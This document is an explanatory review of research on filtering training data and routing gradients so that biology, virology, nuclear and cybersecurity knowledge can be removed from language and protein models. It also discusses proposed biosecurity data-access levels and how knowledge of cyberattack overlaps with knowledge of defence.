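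The papers report this quantity in different forms. A share of 0.05 equals a compute penalty of 95 percent, a compute ratio of 0.05 or a 20-fold slowdown. Shilov's team estimated it from ordinary models of several sizes, as did Rathi and Radford, while Roland and colleagues used one ordinary model's progress during training. Shares from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Biology in Wikipedia

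Shilov and colleagues trained their models on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers labeled each article with only its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles contained 3.7 percent of the tokens. An article about a vaccine might be labeled "medicine and health" even if several of its paragraphs explained the immune system, so a filter that removed only biology articles would miss those paragraphs.

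The researchers compared two filters. The weak filter removed articles labeled as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, the other topics most likely to contain some biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as a model trained on unfiltered data, so they trained more on the remaining articles.

A third model trained on all the articles, but with a method called *selective gradient masking*. After reading a batch of text, a training program computes a *gradient*, which specifies how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. The researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each token. When the model read a biology article, they set the gradient to zero everywhere else:

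gradient used on biology text = (gradient for the reserved parameters, 0 for all others)

The whole network helped predict the article, but only the reserved part learned from it. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which deleted whatever the model had stored there.

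The table gives each model's share of compute as a percentage, averaged over three training runs.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology (to be forgotten) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93 | 33 | 62 |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 110 | 115 | 95 |

The strict filter lowered the share for biology by only one point more than the weak filter did, but it lowered the share for neighboring fields by 60 points more. Gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and kept nearly twice as much neighboring knowledge as the strict filter. It also made training on general subjects slightly less efficient, whereas the filtered models benefited from training on more text about history and culture.

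Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers the best trade-off, because it produced the highest loss on biology at any given loss on the text to be kept. But given the figures in the table, many developers would probably choose the weak filter, which by this measure removed 95 percent of the biology and only 7 percent of the neighboring fields. The researchers acknowledge that filtering might look practical here, but they argue that larger models learn more from each example, so the biology hidden in medical articles would undermine a filter more at that scale. This is plausible, but a model with 254 million parameters is too small to test it.

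The scores also depend on the same classifier as the labels. If a model learned how cells divide from a medical article, the article counted as neighboring material that the model should keep. A biologist might see that knowledge as a failure to remove biology.

### Why mislabeled text does less damage

Masking may have an advantage when some labels are wrong. Once the reserved part specializes in a subject, it should do most of the learning from further text on that subject, even if the text is unlabeled. One test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabeled. After the reserved part was deleted, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into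 the rest of the network.

The leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but Spanish and English are unusually easy to tell apart because they share far fewer words than biology and medical articles do.

Removal by masking was about as durable as removal by filtering. Shilov and colleagues trained each model further on a mixture that included biology text and measured how much of that text it needed to match the ordinary model's knowledge. The masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million tokens. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU, which scrambles internal signals, needed 13 million.

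With the settings used for the table, the version for trusted users, which keeps the part reserved for biology, was poor at biology, with a share of only 15 percent. Looser masking raised the share to 70 percent, but deleting the reserved part then left 12 percent instead of 1 percent. A developer who wants both a knowledgeable specialist model and a safe public one would have to compromise.

The experiment worked in much the same way for "military and warfare", another of Wikipedia's topics. This is still a subject, though it may sound closer to a harm category. It could include an article about a medieval siege as easily as one about modern weapons.

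Later work has applied the method to *mixture-of-experts* models, a common design for large models. These contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. Somebody still has to divide the training text into hazardous and standard sets first.

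### Medicine, one token at a time

Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics in medical exams. Their definition includes virology, immunology and human physiology, but excludes epidemiology, psychiatry and non-medical genetics. Under this definition, the vaccine study's sentences about antibodies would count as medicine, but its description of the statistical software would not.

To label single tokens, the researchers ran text through an existing model and used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into thousands of simpler patterns. Claude described each pattern and judged whether it concerned medicine. After the researchers dropped unreliable descriptions, 600 medical patterns remained. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label could also spread to a neighboring token that activated one, so the whole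 phrase "insert the catheter" was labeled medical, not just "catheter".

This procedure took too much compute to run on an entire corpus, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token because the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "virus" may become clear only later in the sentence.

They then filtered a corpus of educational web pages in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them:

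training loss = sum over tokens of m × (loss on that token)

where m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. For comparison, they trained other models after deleting whole documents that a second classifier had labeled medical.

Deleting documents removed a lot of non-medical text. The second classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only about half of their tokens were medical. In a collection of 100 documents with 1,000 tokens each, the filter would delete 18 documents, with about 9,000 medical tokens and 9,000 others. A token filter would keep the others, many of which are probably biology, since an article about a disease often explains how healthy cells work.

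Filtering word by word also catches medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Only about 23 percent of documents had no medical tokens, so a filter that removes whole documents would have to delete most of the corpus to catch every medical passage.

The document filter did worse even though its classifier had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the token classifier (0.94 compared with 0.89). Even a correct document label applies to everything in the document, including the biology.

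To check that the finer labels helped, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at many filtering levels, from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. When token-filtered and document-filtered models had the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models consistently had lower loss on biology papers.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for deleting documents. An ordinary model would therefore need about 0.014 percent of the training compute to predict medical papers as well as the token-filtered model, and about 3.3 percent to match the document-filtered model.

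These figures can also be expressed as the size of an ordinary model that would do as well. Rathi and Radford increased model size and the amount of training text together, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold reduction in compute therefore corresponds to an ordinary model about 84 times smaller, with around 22 million parameters, and a 30-fold reduction corresponds to one with about 330 million. The smallest models in the main comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure probably relies on extending the trend to smaller models.

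The slowdown is also much larger than the difference in loss behind it. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to

compute^(−0.05)

where the exponent is only an illustration. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then mean a loss 56 percent higher than the ordinary model's, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss 19 percent higher. The token-filtered model predicts medical text much worse, but it would be wrong to conclude that it knows 7,000 times less medicine, or that teaching it medicine later would take 7,000 times as much compute.

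Because loss masking acts directly on the loss, Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Filtering tokens slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When the models wrote their own answers to common health questions, the token-filtered ones were correct at most a tenth as often as the ordinary model. For example, one token-filtered model said that a cold is "a lack of heat" when asked how to tell a cold from Covid.

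The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. This is a partly reassuring answer to O'Brien's question of whether filtering would weaken as models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn from the few examples the filter misses.

The researchers also deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, and even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A looser threshold, which removes more text, made up for a weak classifier in larger models but also raised the loss on subjects they wanted to keep.

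Finer labels don't help at every step. *DETER* reports that actively suppressing medicine during training had more concentrated effects when the researchers chose the text by token, but choosing it by document made medicine harder for the model to learn afterward. The paper suggests that errors in the token labels may partly explain the second result.

### Four removable modules

Roland and colleagues extended the idea behind selective gradient masking to several fields at once. Their method, *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), adds four small networks, called modules, to every layer of a model. Each module belongs to one field. If h is the signal that enters a layer's main processing block, the block's output is

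core(h) + a × virology(h) + b × cybersecurity(h) + c × nuclear(h) + d × Lisp(h)

where a, b, c and d are each 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiment the core learned from only about half of the specialist batches. A developer can change that proportion. In tests on children's stories, letting the core learn from every specialist batch improved the model's performance on the subjects it was meant to keep, but also left more knowledge of a module's subject in the model after the researchers switched that module off.

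Those stories had 48 labeled topics, and four of them, including alien encounters, had modules. Given a story about a strange noise outside a house, the model continued it with a glowing object and a small alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots as the visitors when it was off. Averaged over the removed topics, the share of compute was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering. Even a model that had never trained on a topic could predict stories about it fairly well, because most of the language in children's stories is the same whatever the topic.

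In the realistic experiment, the source of each text determined its label. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, a collection of life-science literature. The nuclear physics texts came from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's research repository, and from arXiv. The cybersecurity texts came from arXiv categories that also include networking and operating systems. Lisp code was labeled by its programming language alone. Each field supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 percent of the total, and the rest was educational web text, other code and general arXiv papers.

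Sorting text by source is easy and consistent, but the source is a poor guide to what a text contains. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp from the general code, but they describe no similar step for the web text. A web page explaining how viruses copy themselves would therefore have counted as general knowledge, and switching off the virology module would not have removed what the model learned from that page.

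The general arXiv papers served as a control for style. Without them, a module might have reduced loss just by learning what a research paper looks like. They are a weaker control for virology because the virology papers came from a different collection. The virology module could also have learned some general biology and the style of biomedical writing. None of the main measures covers a neighboring field such as immunology, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge of immunology was lost along with virology.

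At 800 million parameters, GRAM performed about as well as five separate models, each trained on general text and at most one of the special fields, while using only a fifth of their combined training compute. Training a model on general text alone and then adding a small adapter for each field is simpler and worked nearly as well. But turning on all four adapters made that model worse at virology and the other subjects, whereas turning on all four of GRAM's modules hardly changed its virology score.

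### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, keeping text from the special fields at 1 percent of the amount of general text. They compared versions that retained virology but lost cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, the share of compute on the removed fields fell as models grew, while performance on general text stayed near that of the ordinary model.

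Removal was far from complete in the smaller models. In a side experiment at 200 million parameters, a GRAM model with the modules for the removed fields switched off still predicted those fields as well as an ordinary model 69 percent of the way through its training. The researchers think small models improve at predicting specialist papers mostly because they get better at language in general, which they can learn from any text. A larger model also learns the specialist content, so removing that content makes more difference.

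The results for the largest models are less certain. Below 2 billion parameters, the researchers trained three models for each result, but at 2 billion and 5 billion they trained only one. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the field it was meant to keep. The researchers attribute this to changing how the training program combined gradients without reducing how often the model saw specialist text to match. They expect GRAM would have scored about the same as filtering with better settings.

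Roland and colleagues note in a post about the work that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though the share falls. Suppose a small ordinary model scores 40 on a cybersecurity test and its filtered version scores 35, while a large one scores 80 and its filtered version 50. The gap has grown from 5 points to 30, but the large filtered model knows more about cybersecurity than the small ordinary one. AI companies' thresholds for uplift compare a model with fixed baselines, such as the tools available in 2021, so a large enough filtered model could still cross a threshold.

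Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it hasn't used GRAM in any production models and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has yet tested how well the modules would keep working after developers turn such a model into an assistant.

### When half the labels are missing

Real corpora seldom come with complete labels, so Roland and colleagues also removed the labels from half of the training text. The filter had to treat unlabeled text as general text, so it let through a lot of specialist material. GRAM trained on the unlabeled text with every module on, so that the right module could learn from it even without a label.

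At 400 million parameters, the share of compute on the four removed fields was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and the adapters. GRAM did slightly worse than filtering on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The likely explanation is that a part of the network that already specializes in a subject absorbs most of the new text about it. Shilov and colleagues found evidence for this with Spanish, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested it directly.

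### Fields of study and harmful uses

The labels in these experiments separate one field from another, but none separates harmful uses of virology from harmless ones. When Roland and colleagues switched off a module and looked at individual words, loss rose mostly on the vocabulary of the module's field, such as "viral" and "latency" in a sentence about a herpes virus, or "fission" in one about nuclear physics. They chose the sentences as illustrations, but the effect is what one would expect from subject labels.

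Filtering a whole field can also make it harder to draw a finer boundary later. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models were easy to train to refuse medical questions. The largest model trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as an ordinary model given the same refusal training, and it kept answering questions on other subjects. They think the model only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text.

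But when they tested whether small models' internal signals could be used to tell neurology from infectious disease, the token-filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one. A developer could probably teach a token-filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would have more trouble teaching it to refuse only the dangerous ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on a wider range of studies and reaches a compatible conclusion, that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit unsafe capabilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones.

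Roland and colleagues list this problem first among the limitations of their work. They write that when a capability a developer wants to remove overlaps substantially with ones worth keeping, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method." The warning applies to filtering as well as modules, since both start by dividing the training text.

How entangled a subject is with others inside a model depends partly on training. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) trained six models, using selective gradient masking to separate biology from other subjects for anywhere from none to all of the training. Unlearning then did more collateral damage in models where biology was more entangled with the rest. A developer may therefore be able to make a field easier to remove by planning for it from the start. Training may still be unable to separate two uses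 of one laboratory method, because the same paragraph might describe both.

GRAM's modules partly avoid this problem, much like the structured access that the WMDP researchers proposed for unlearned models. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a version with the virology module on and the nuclear physics module off, without anyone having to sort virology papers into safe and dangerous ones.

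A developer who wanted the public version to keep ordinary virology would need labels within the field, and experts don't always agree on those. GRAM's tolerance of missing labels might help, but Roland and colleagues tested this by removing labels without regard to what the text said. Expert disagreements are likely to cluster on the papers closest to the boundary, and Roland and colleagues list content-dependent errors like these among the questions they still want to study.

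## Do biological sequence databases follow the lines that policy draws?

Nearly every entry in a biological sequence database records the organism it came from, while text rarely comes with complete labels. Researchers use these databases to train models that work on proteins or DNA instead of English. A filter for such a model should avoid many of the errors of the word list in *Deep Ignorance*, because a program can look up whether a protein comes from a virus. But policymakers worry about what a virus can do, such as spread from person to person, and the databases aren't organized by those abilities.

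### Sorted by species and similarity

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using one letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. ESM-2, a family of protein models, learns to predict hidden letters in these strings by assigning a probability to each possible amino acid. Loss is calculated as it is for words, and blind guessing among 20 letters gives a loss of about 3. Genome models work on the four letters of DNA. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that one of them, Evo 2, learns to predict the next letter of a genome much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word.

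ESM-2's training data come from UniRef50, a database that groups similar proteins and picks one to represent each group. Its 2021 version has nearly 50 million representatives, each labeled with a number that marks its organism's place in the tree of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe adding similar labels to some of Evo 2's training sequences. These labels give an organism's full lineage, from its domain (such as bacteria) down to its species.

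A trait like transmissibility doesn't follow the branches of this tree. Closely related viruses can differ greatly in how easily they spread among people, and unrelated viruses can spread in much the same way.

Even without labels, though, sequences contain information about function. Evo 2 gave low probabilities to mutations in the signals that mark where a gene starts, although nobody had annotated those signals in its training data. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* notes that bacterial genes with related functions tend to be near each other in the genome, so a model can learn something about a gene from its neighbors. A developer can't assume that a model has learned nothing about function just because the training data didn't label it.

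### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. This rule is easy to apply, but it excludes a virus that discolors tulips as well as one that kills people.

Brixi and colleagues report that the exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2 predicted the excluded kind of genome poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. When the team tried to generate such proteins with the model, the results were effectively random. However, the team didn't compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version, so these results don't show how well the model would have done without the exclusion.

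Arc Institute, the nonprofit that led the work, says in its announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), that the scientists excluded "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms". The preprint describes excluding only viruses, and the developers tested the model on the genomes of several disease-causing bacteria, including the one that causes tuberculosis. The announcement used "pathogen", a category defined by effects, in place of "virus", a taxonomic group, which would mislead a policymaker who read only the announcement.

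The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model that anyone can download, used several kinds of boundary to decide what to remove. They filtered the training data to remove proteins found almost exclusively in viruses, proteins from organisms on the US select agent list, and anything that closely resembled either. They also removed 14 percent of the keywords that users could put in a prompt, because they related to viruses or toxins.

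They did train an unfiltered version for comparison. In one test, the models ranked mutations by how well the altered protein would work, and the rankings were compared with laboratory results. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Filtering lowered the average score from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on others. It had less effect on predicting the shapes of viral proteins, where accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

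The two teams drew different boundaries partly because they had no standard to follow. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data.

### Filtering ESM-2 in nested tiers

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues compared several such boundaries in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full database and on filtered versions of it. Each tier in the table includes everything in the tiers below it.

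| Tier | What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The researchers defined two narrower groups, human viruses on official control lists and influenza A, for testing only. They trained the largest model only on the full database and on the versions produced by the two broadest filters.

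Even with a complete family tree, the tiers only approximate what their names suggest. Tier 3 includes a whole family if any member has a recorded human host, so a retrovirus that infects only cats counts as human-infecting because HIV belongs to the same family. The researchers also made corrections by hand, adding nine control-list entries that their program couldn't match to the tree, deleting one false match, and adding three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

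Tier 0 shows how different the results are when the same database is sorted by species and by similarity. The researchers counted a protein as a close relative if at least 30 percent of its amino acids matched a viral protein over most of its length. This added about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, more than four times the number of viral ones.

Removing all viral proteins (tier 1) raised the loss on viral test proteins by 0.006 in the smallest model and by 0.173 in the largest. A rise of 0.173 means the model typically gives the right amino acid a probability about 16 percent lower. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. Also removing the close relatives raised the largest model's loss on viral proteins by another 0.086.

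Two other tests gave similar results. The largest model's average score for ranking mutations fell by 0.124 on viral proteins and hardly changed on others. The model also became slightly worse at predicting which distant parts of a folded viral protein touch, and slightly better at this for non-viral proteins.

Filtering had more effect on larger models because unfiltered models learned more about viruses as they grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the tier 1 model's by 0.071, while both gained about 0.23 on non-viral proteins. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, had found the same trend in models trained on text.

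The good results for non-viral proteins are less certain for tier 0. Maiwald and colleagues measured loss on a random sample of 3,000 non-viral proteins. If the sample is typical, only about 120 of them resemble viral proteins so closely that the filter would have removed others like them. The average could look good even if the model does much worse on the proteins nearest the boundary, much as the average over all MMLU subjects hid the drop in virology in the unlearning experiments.

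### Why most of the loss fell on one family

The filter removed every viral family from the training data, but most of the measured effect was on retroviruses. They made up about 3 percent of the viral proteins removed and 18 percent of those in the test. In the largest model, they accounted for about 77.5 percent of the added loss, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. In the mutation test, six of the 31 sets of viral measurements concerned retroviruses, and those six contributed just over half of the total drop.

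The table shows how unevenly the tier 1 filter affected the model with 650 million parameters. The third group consists mainly of retroviruses.

| Test proteins | Number tested | Average rise in loss | Share of total rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other families that infect eukaryotes but not humans | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
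| Families that infect humans, excluding viruses on control lists | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Viruses on control lists, excluding influenza A | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The shares depend partly on how many proteins the researchers chose to test from each group, so the average rise is the better measure. By that measure too, the viruses on control lists, which policymakers care about most, lost much less than the unlisted ones.

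The main reason seems to be that the unfiltered model predicted retrovirus sequences far better than those of other families. At the largest size, its loss on them was 1.05, compared with 1.64 for the next best family. This is roughly the difference between choosing among three equally likely amino acids and choosing among five.

Suppose a model trained without any viral sequences has a loss of 2.6 on each of two virus families. A model trained on the unfiltered data has a loss of 1.0 on the first family, which it has learned well, and 2.5 on the second, which it has barely learned. Filtering removes both families completely, but it raises the loss by 1.6 on the first and only 0.1 on the second. The average rise is 0.85, which is far from the figure for either family.

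A small rise in loss can also mean that the model learned about a family from data the filter left in. Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations. Loss tended to rise more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well, but removing close relatives raised it further, which suggests that the model had also learned something about viruses from non-viral proteins. To judge whether the filtered model can still predict a family well, a developer has to look at its final loss on that family as well as the change.

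The results for individual families may not carry over to other models. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins, so a model that had learned the listed viruses well could lose much more if its developers removed them from the training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. They caution that nobody has a way to convert such scores into biological risk.

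Narrow filters worked better here than Wei reported for text about weapons. In the model with 650 million parameters, tier 3 raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Tier 0 removed 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss by only 0.161. The narrower filters also had little effect on the virus families they left in. It seems that ESM-2 learns about a family mostly from that family's own proteins, whereas a language model can learn general biology from almost any paper in the field.

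Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless found that filtering was not a durable safeguard for models that anyone can download, a risk that Brixi and colleagues had acknowledged for Evo 2. Maiwald's team suggests that controlling access to the models or to sensitive data may also be necessary.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Two of the study's researchers, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also contributed to a proposal for controlling the data, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). *Science* published a companion article on the framework in February 2026.

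| Level | What the data could help a model learn | Proposed condition for access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered by the other levels | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
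| BDL-4 | Enhanced versions of such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

Like the AI companies' thresholds, the levels start from what a model might be able to do. But they also refer to families of viruses, and Bloomfield and colleagues list example types of data for each restricted level. This gives database operators more specific guidance than a phrase like "significantly help". BDL-1 follows almost the same line as the Evo 2 exclusion.

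The higher levels mostly concern *functional data*, which link a virus's sequence to what the virus does. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies the lack of such data as a current barrier to more capable models. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a National Academies report found that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Developers therefore couldn't easily replace restricted functional data.

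Most biological data would stay open under BDL-0. The rules would cover only newly created data, so the viral proteins already in public databases would stay there. At the two highest levels, approved scientists would run their programs inside a secure computing system and take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way through the OpenSAFELY system.

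Assigning data to a level still requires a forecast, because the definitions cover data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn the traits in question. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize older US research rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, a standard they consider too vague. They know that their own levels need more work, and want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn them into objective rules about particular virus families, types of data and quantities. Those rules would resemble governments' existing pathogen lists, but would also specify kinds of measurement. Pannu and Bloomfield discuss the difficulty of classifying data by capability instead of by pathogen in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026).

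The framework also assumes that training on data mainly teaches a model things closely related to that data. The ESM-2 results partly support this, since removing a family mostly affected results for that family. But those models learned to rank mutations from sequences, without functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalize far enough from sequences.

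### Access during an outbreak

A data restriction could do the most damage at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic commentary from an academic at the University of Virginia, applies the proposal to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10. Within weeks, other teams were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine makers were choosing designs before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March. Much of the functional data from those weeks might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Even the genome appears to fit the description of BDL-1.

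Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and a panel of experts would have had to decide before the evidence was available. The commentary calls for an exception that takes effect quickly and doesn't depend on a committee. An automatic trigger might work, but it would have to err toward openness, and the released data couldn't be recalled if the outbreak turned out to be small.

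*Responsible AI in biotechnology* also reports warnings that restrictions could impede research and international collaboration in ordinary times. It notes that WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking drug resistance. It also cites experts who doubt that leaving out pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told the US government that it did not expect scientists to agree on which safeguard works best.

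Some proposals put more weight on who is asking. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan from NTI|bio, a biosecurity organization, to match checks on users to the risk of the biological model they want to use. The commentary questions whether academic developers will readily adopt the plan, since universities reward them for releasing models openly. *Know your scientist* argues that content-based restrictions are inadequate for biology and should be combined with identity checks, vouching by research institutions and monitoring over time.

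Identity checks could help when the same data has both beneficial and harmful uses, because sorting by content can't separate them. If the vaccine team in our example measured which variants of a virus escape antibodies, the results would show whether the vaccine was likely to keep working. A model trained on those results would also learn which changes help the virus evade immunity, so they would probably belong in one of the two highest levels. With identity checks, the team could apply for access to similar data from other laboratories but would have to wait for approval.

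## Can knowledge of cyberattack be separated from knowledge of defense?

A security bug report raises the same problem as the vaccine paper. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maintainers where the flaw is, how to trigger it and what an intruder could gain. The maintainers need all of this to judge how urgent the flaw is and to fix it, but an intruder who read the report could use it too.

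### Why weakness and repair appear together

A security repair makes sense only to someone who knows what weakness it fixes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw that one of the company's models found in Google's Chrome browser, including which safety check the software skipped and what an attacker could do as a result. A programmer who reads the description learns which check to restore. Without the part about the attack, the restored check would look unnecessary, and somebody might later delete it to make the browser faster.

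Security courses and papers cover attack and defense together for similar reasons. Students who want to protect a network have to know what an intruder would try. Some go on to work in *penetration testing*, where an organization hires people to break into its own systems. A researcher who proposes a new defense usually has to show an attack that it stops.

Security researchers restrict dangerous details by date rather than by subject. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a custom in which the finder of a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a *patch* (a corrective update) if the maintainers finish one sooner. The delay doesn't change the information, but it gives more people time to protect themselves. Public reports in a training corpus therefore often describe flaws that maintainers have already fixed, though a model can still learn from them how to look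 for new ones.

Much of the skill used in both cyberattack and defense is general programming skill. To find a security flaw, a person has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, and test the guess, just as a programmer does when tracking down an ordinary crash. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) acknowledges that the steady improvement in its models' coding has "direct implications for cybersecurity". A developer could remove that skill only by making the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

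### Three meanings of "cyber"

Policies and experiments use the word "cyber" for quite different things.

| Label | What it sorts | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Models | Automated attacks, and the automated discovery and use of software flaws |
| WMDP's cybersecurity questions | Exam questions | Reconnaissance; weaponization and vulnerability discovery; exploitation; post-exploitation |
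| GRAM's cybersecurity module | Research papers | arXiv's categories for cryptography and security, networking, and operating systems |

Two experiments treated text about operating systems differently. Roland and colleagues included papers on operating systems among those their cybersecurity module could remove. Li and colleagues searched for operating systems, among other subjects, when they collected computing text that a model should keep after unlearning. A paper on making a phone's battery last longer might therefore count as cyber knowledge in the first experiment and as harmless background in the second. A forum post about a flaw in a shopping website would fall outside GRAM's label because it isn't on arXiv.

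The sources also disagree about particular skills, such as *reverse engineering*, which means working out how a program behaves without seeing its source code. Li and colleagues divide security knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest includes basic facts, such as that ransomware is a type of malicious software, and the highest includes attacks on power grids. They put reverse engineering in the middle level, which is the knowledge they want to remove. In April 2026, OpenAI offered reverse engineering to approved users as a defensive feature, because it lets them check whether a program is malicious.

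OpenAI's documents treat vulnerability discovery as both a risk and a defense. The company's High threshold covers models that automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, while vulnerability discovery comes first in its list of defensive work that approved users can do. These positions are consistent because the company cares about who finds the vulnerability and what they do next, so the name of the activity isn't enough to determine what a filter should remove.

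### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let outsiders take control of a server. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI said AI had found the problem before attackers did.

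Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, developed working attacks and told the foundation that maintains PHP. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that a small group of maintainers had long known of the issue.

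For those two years, people knew about the weakness but lacked the knowledge of attack that would have shown them it was dangerous. A working attack gave them a reason to fix it. A model with no offensive knowledge might have detected the same weakness and also rated it as not urgent.

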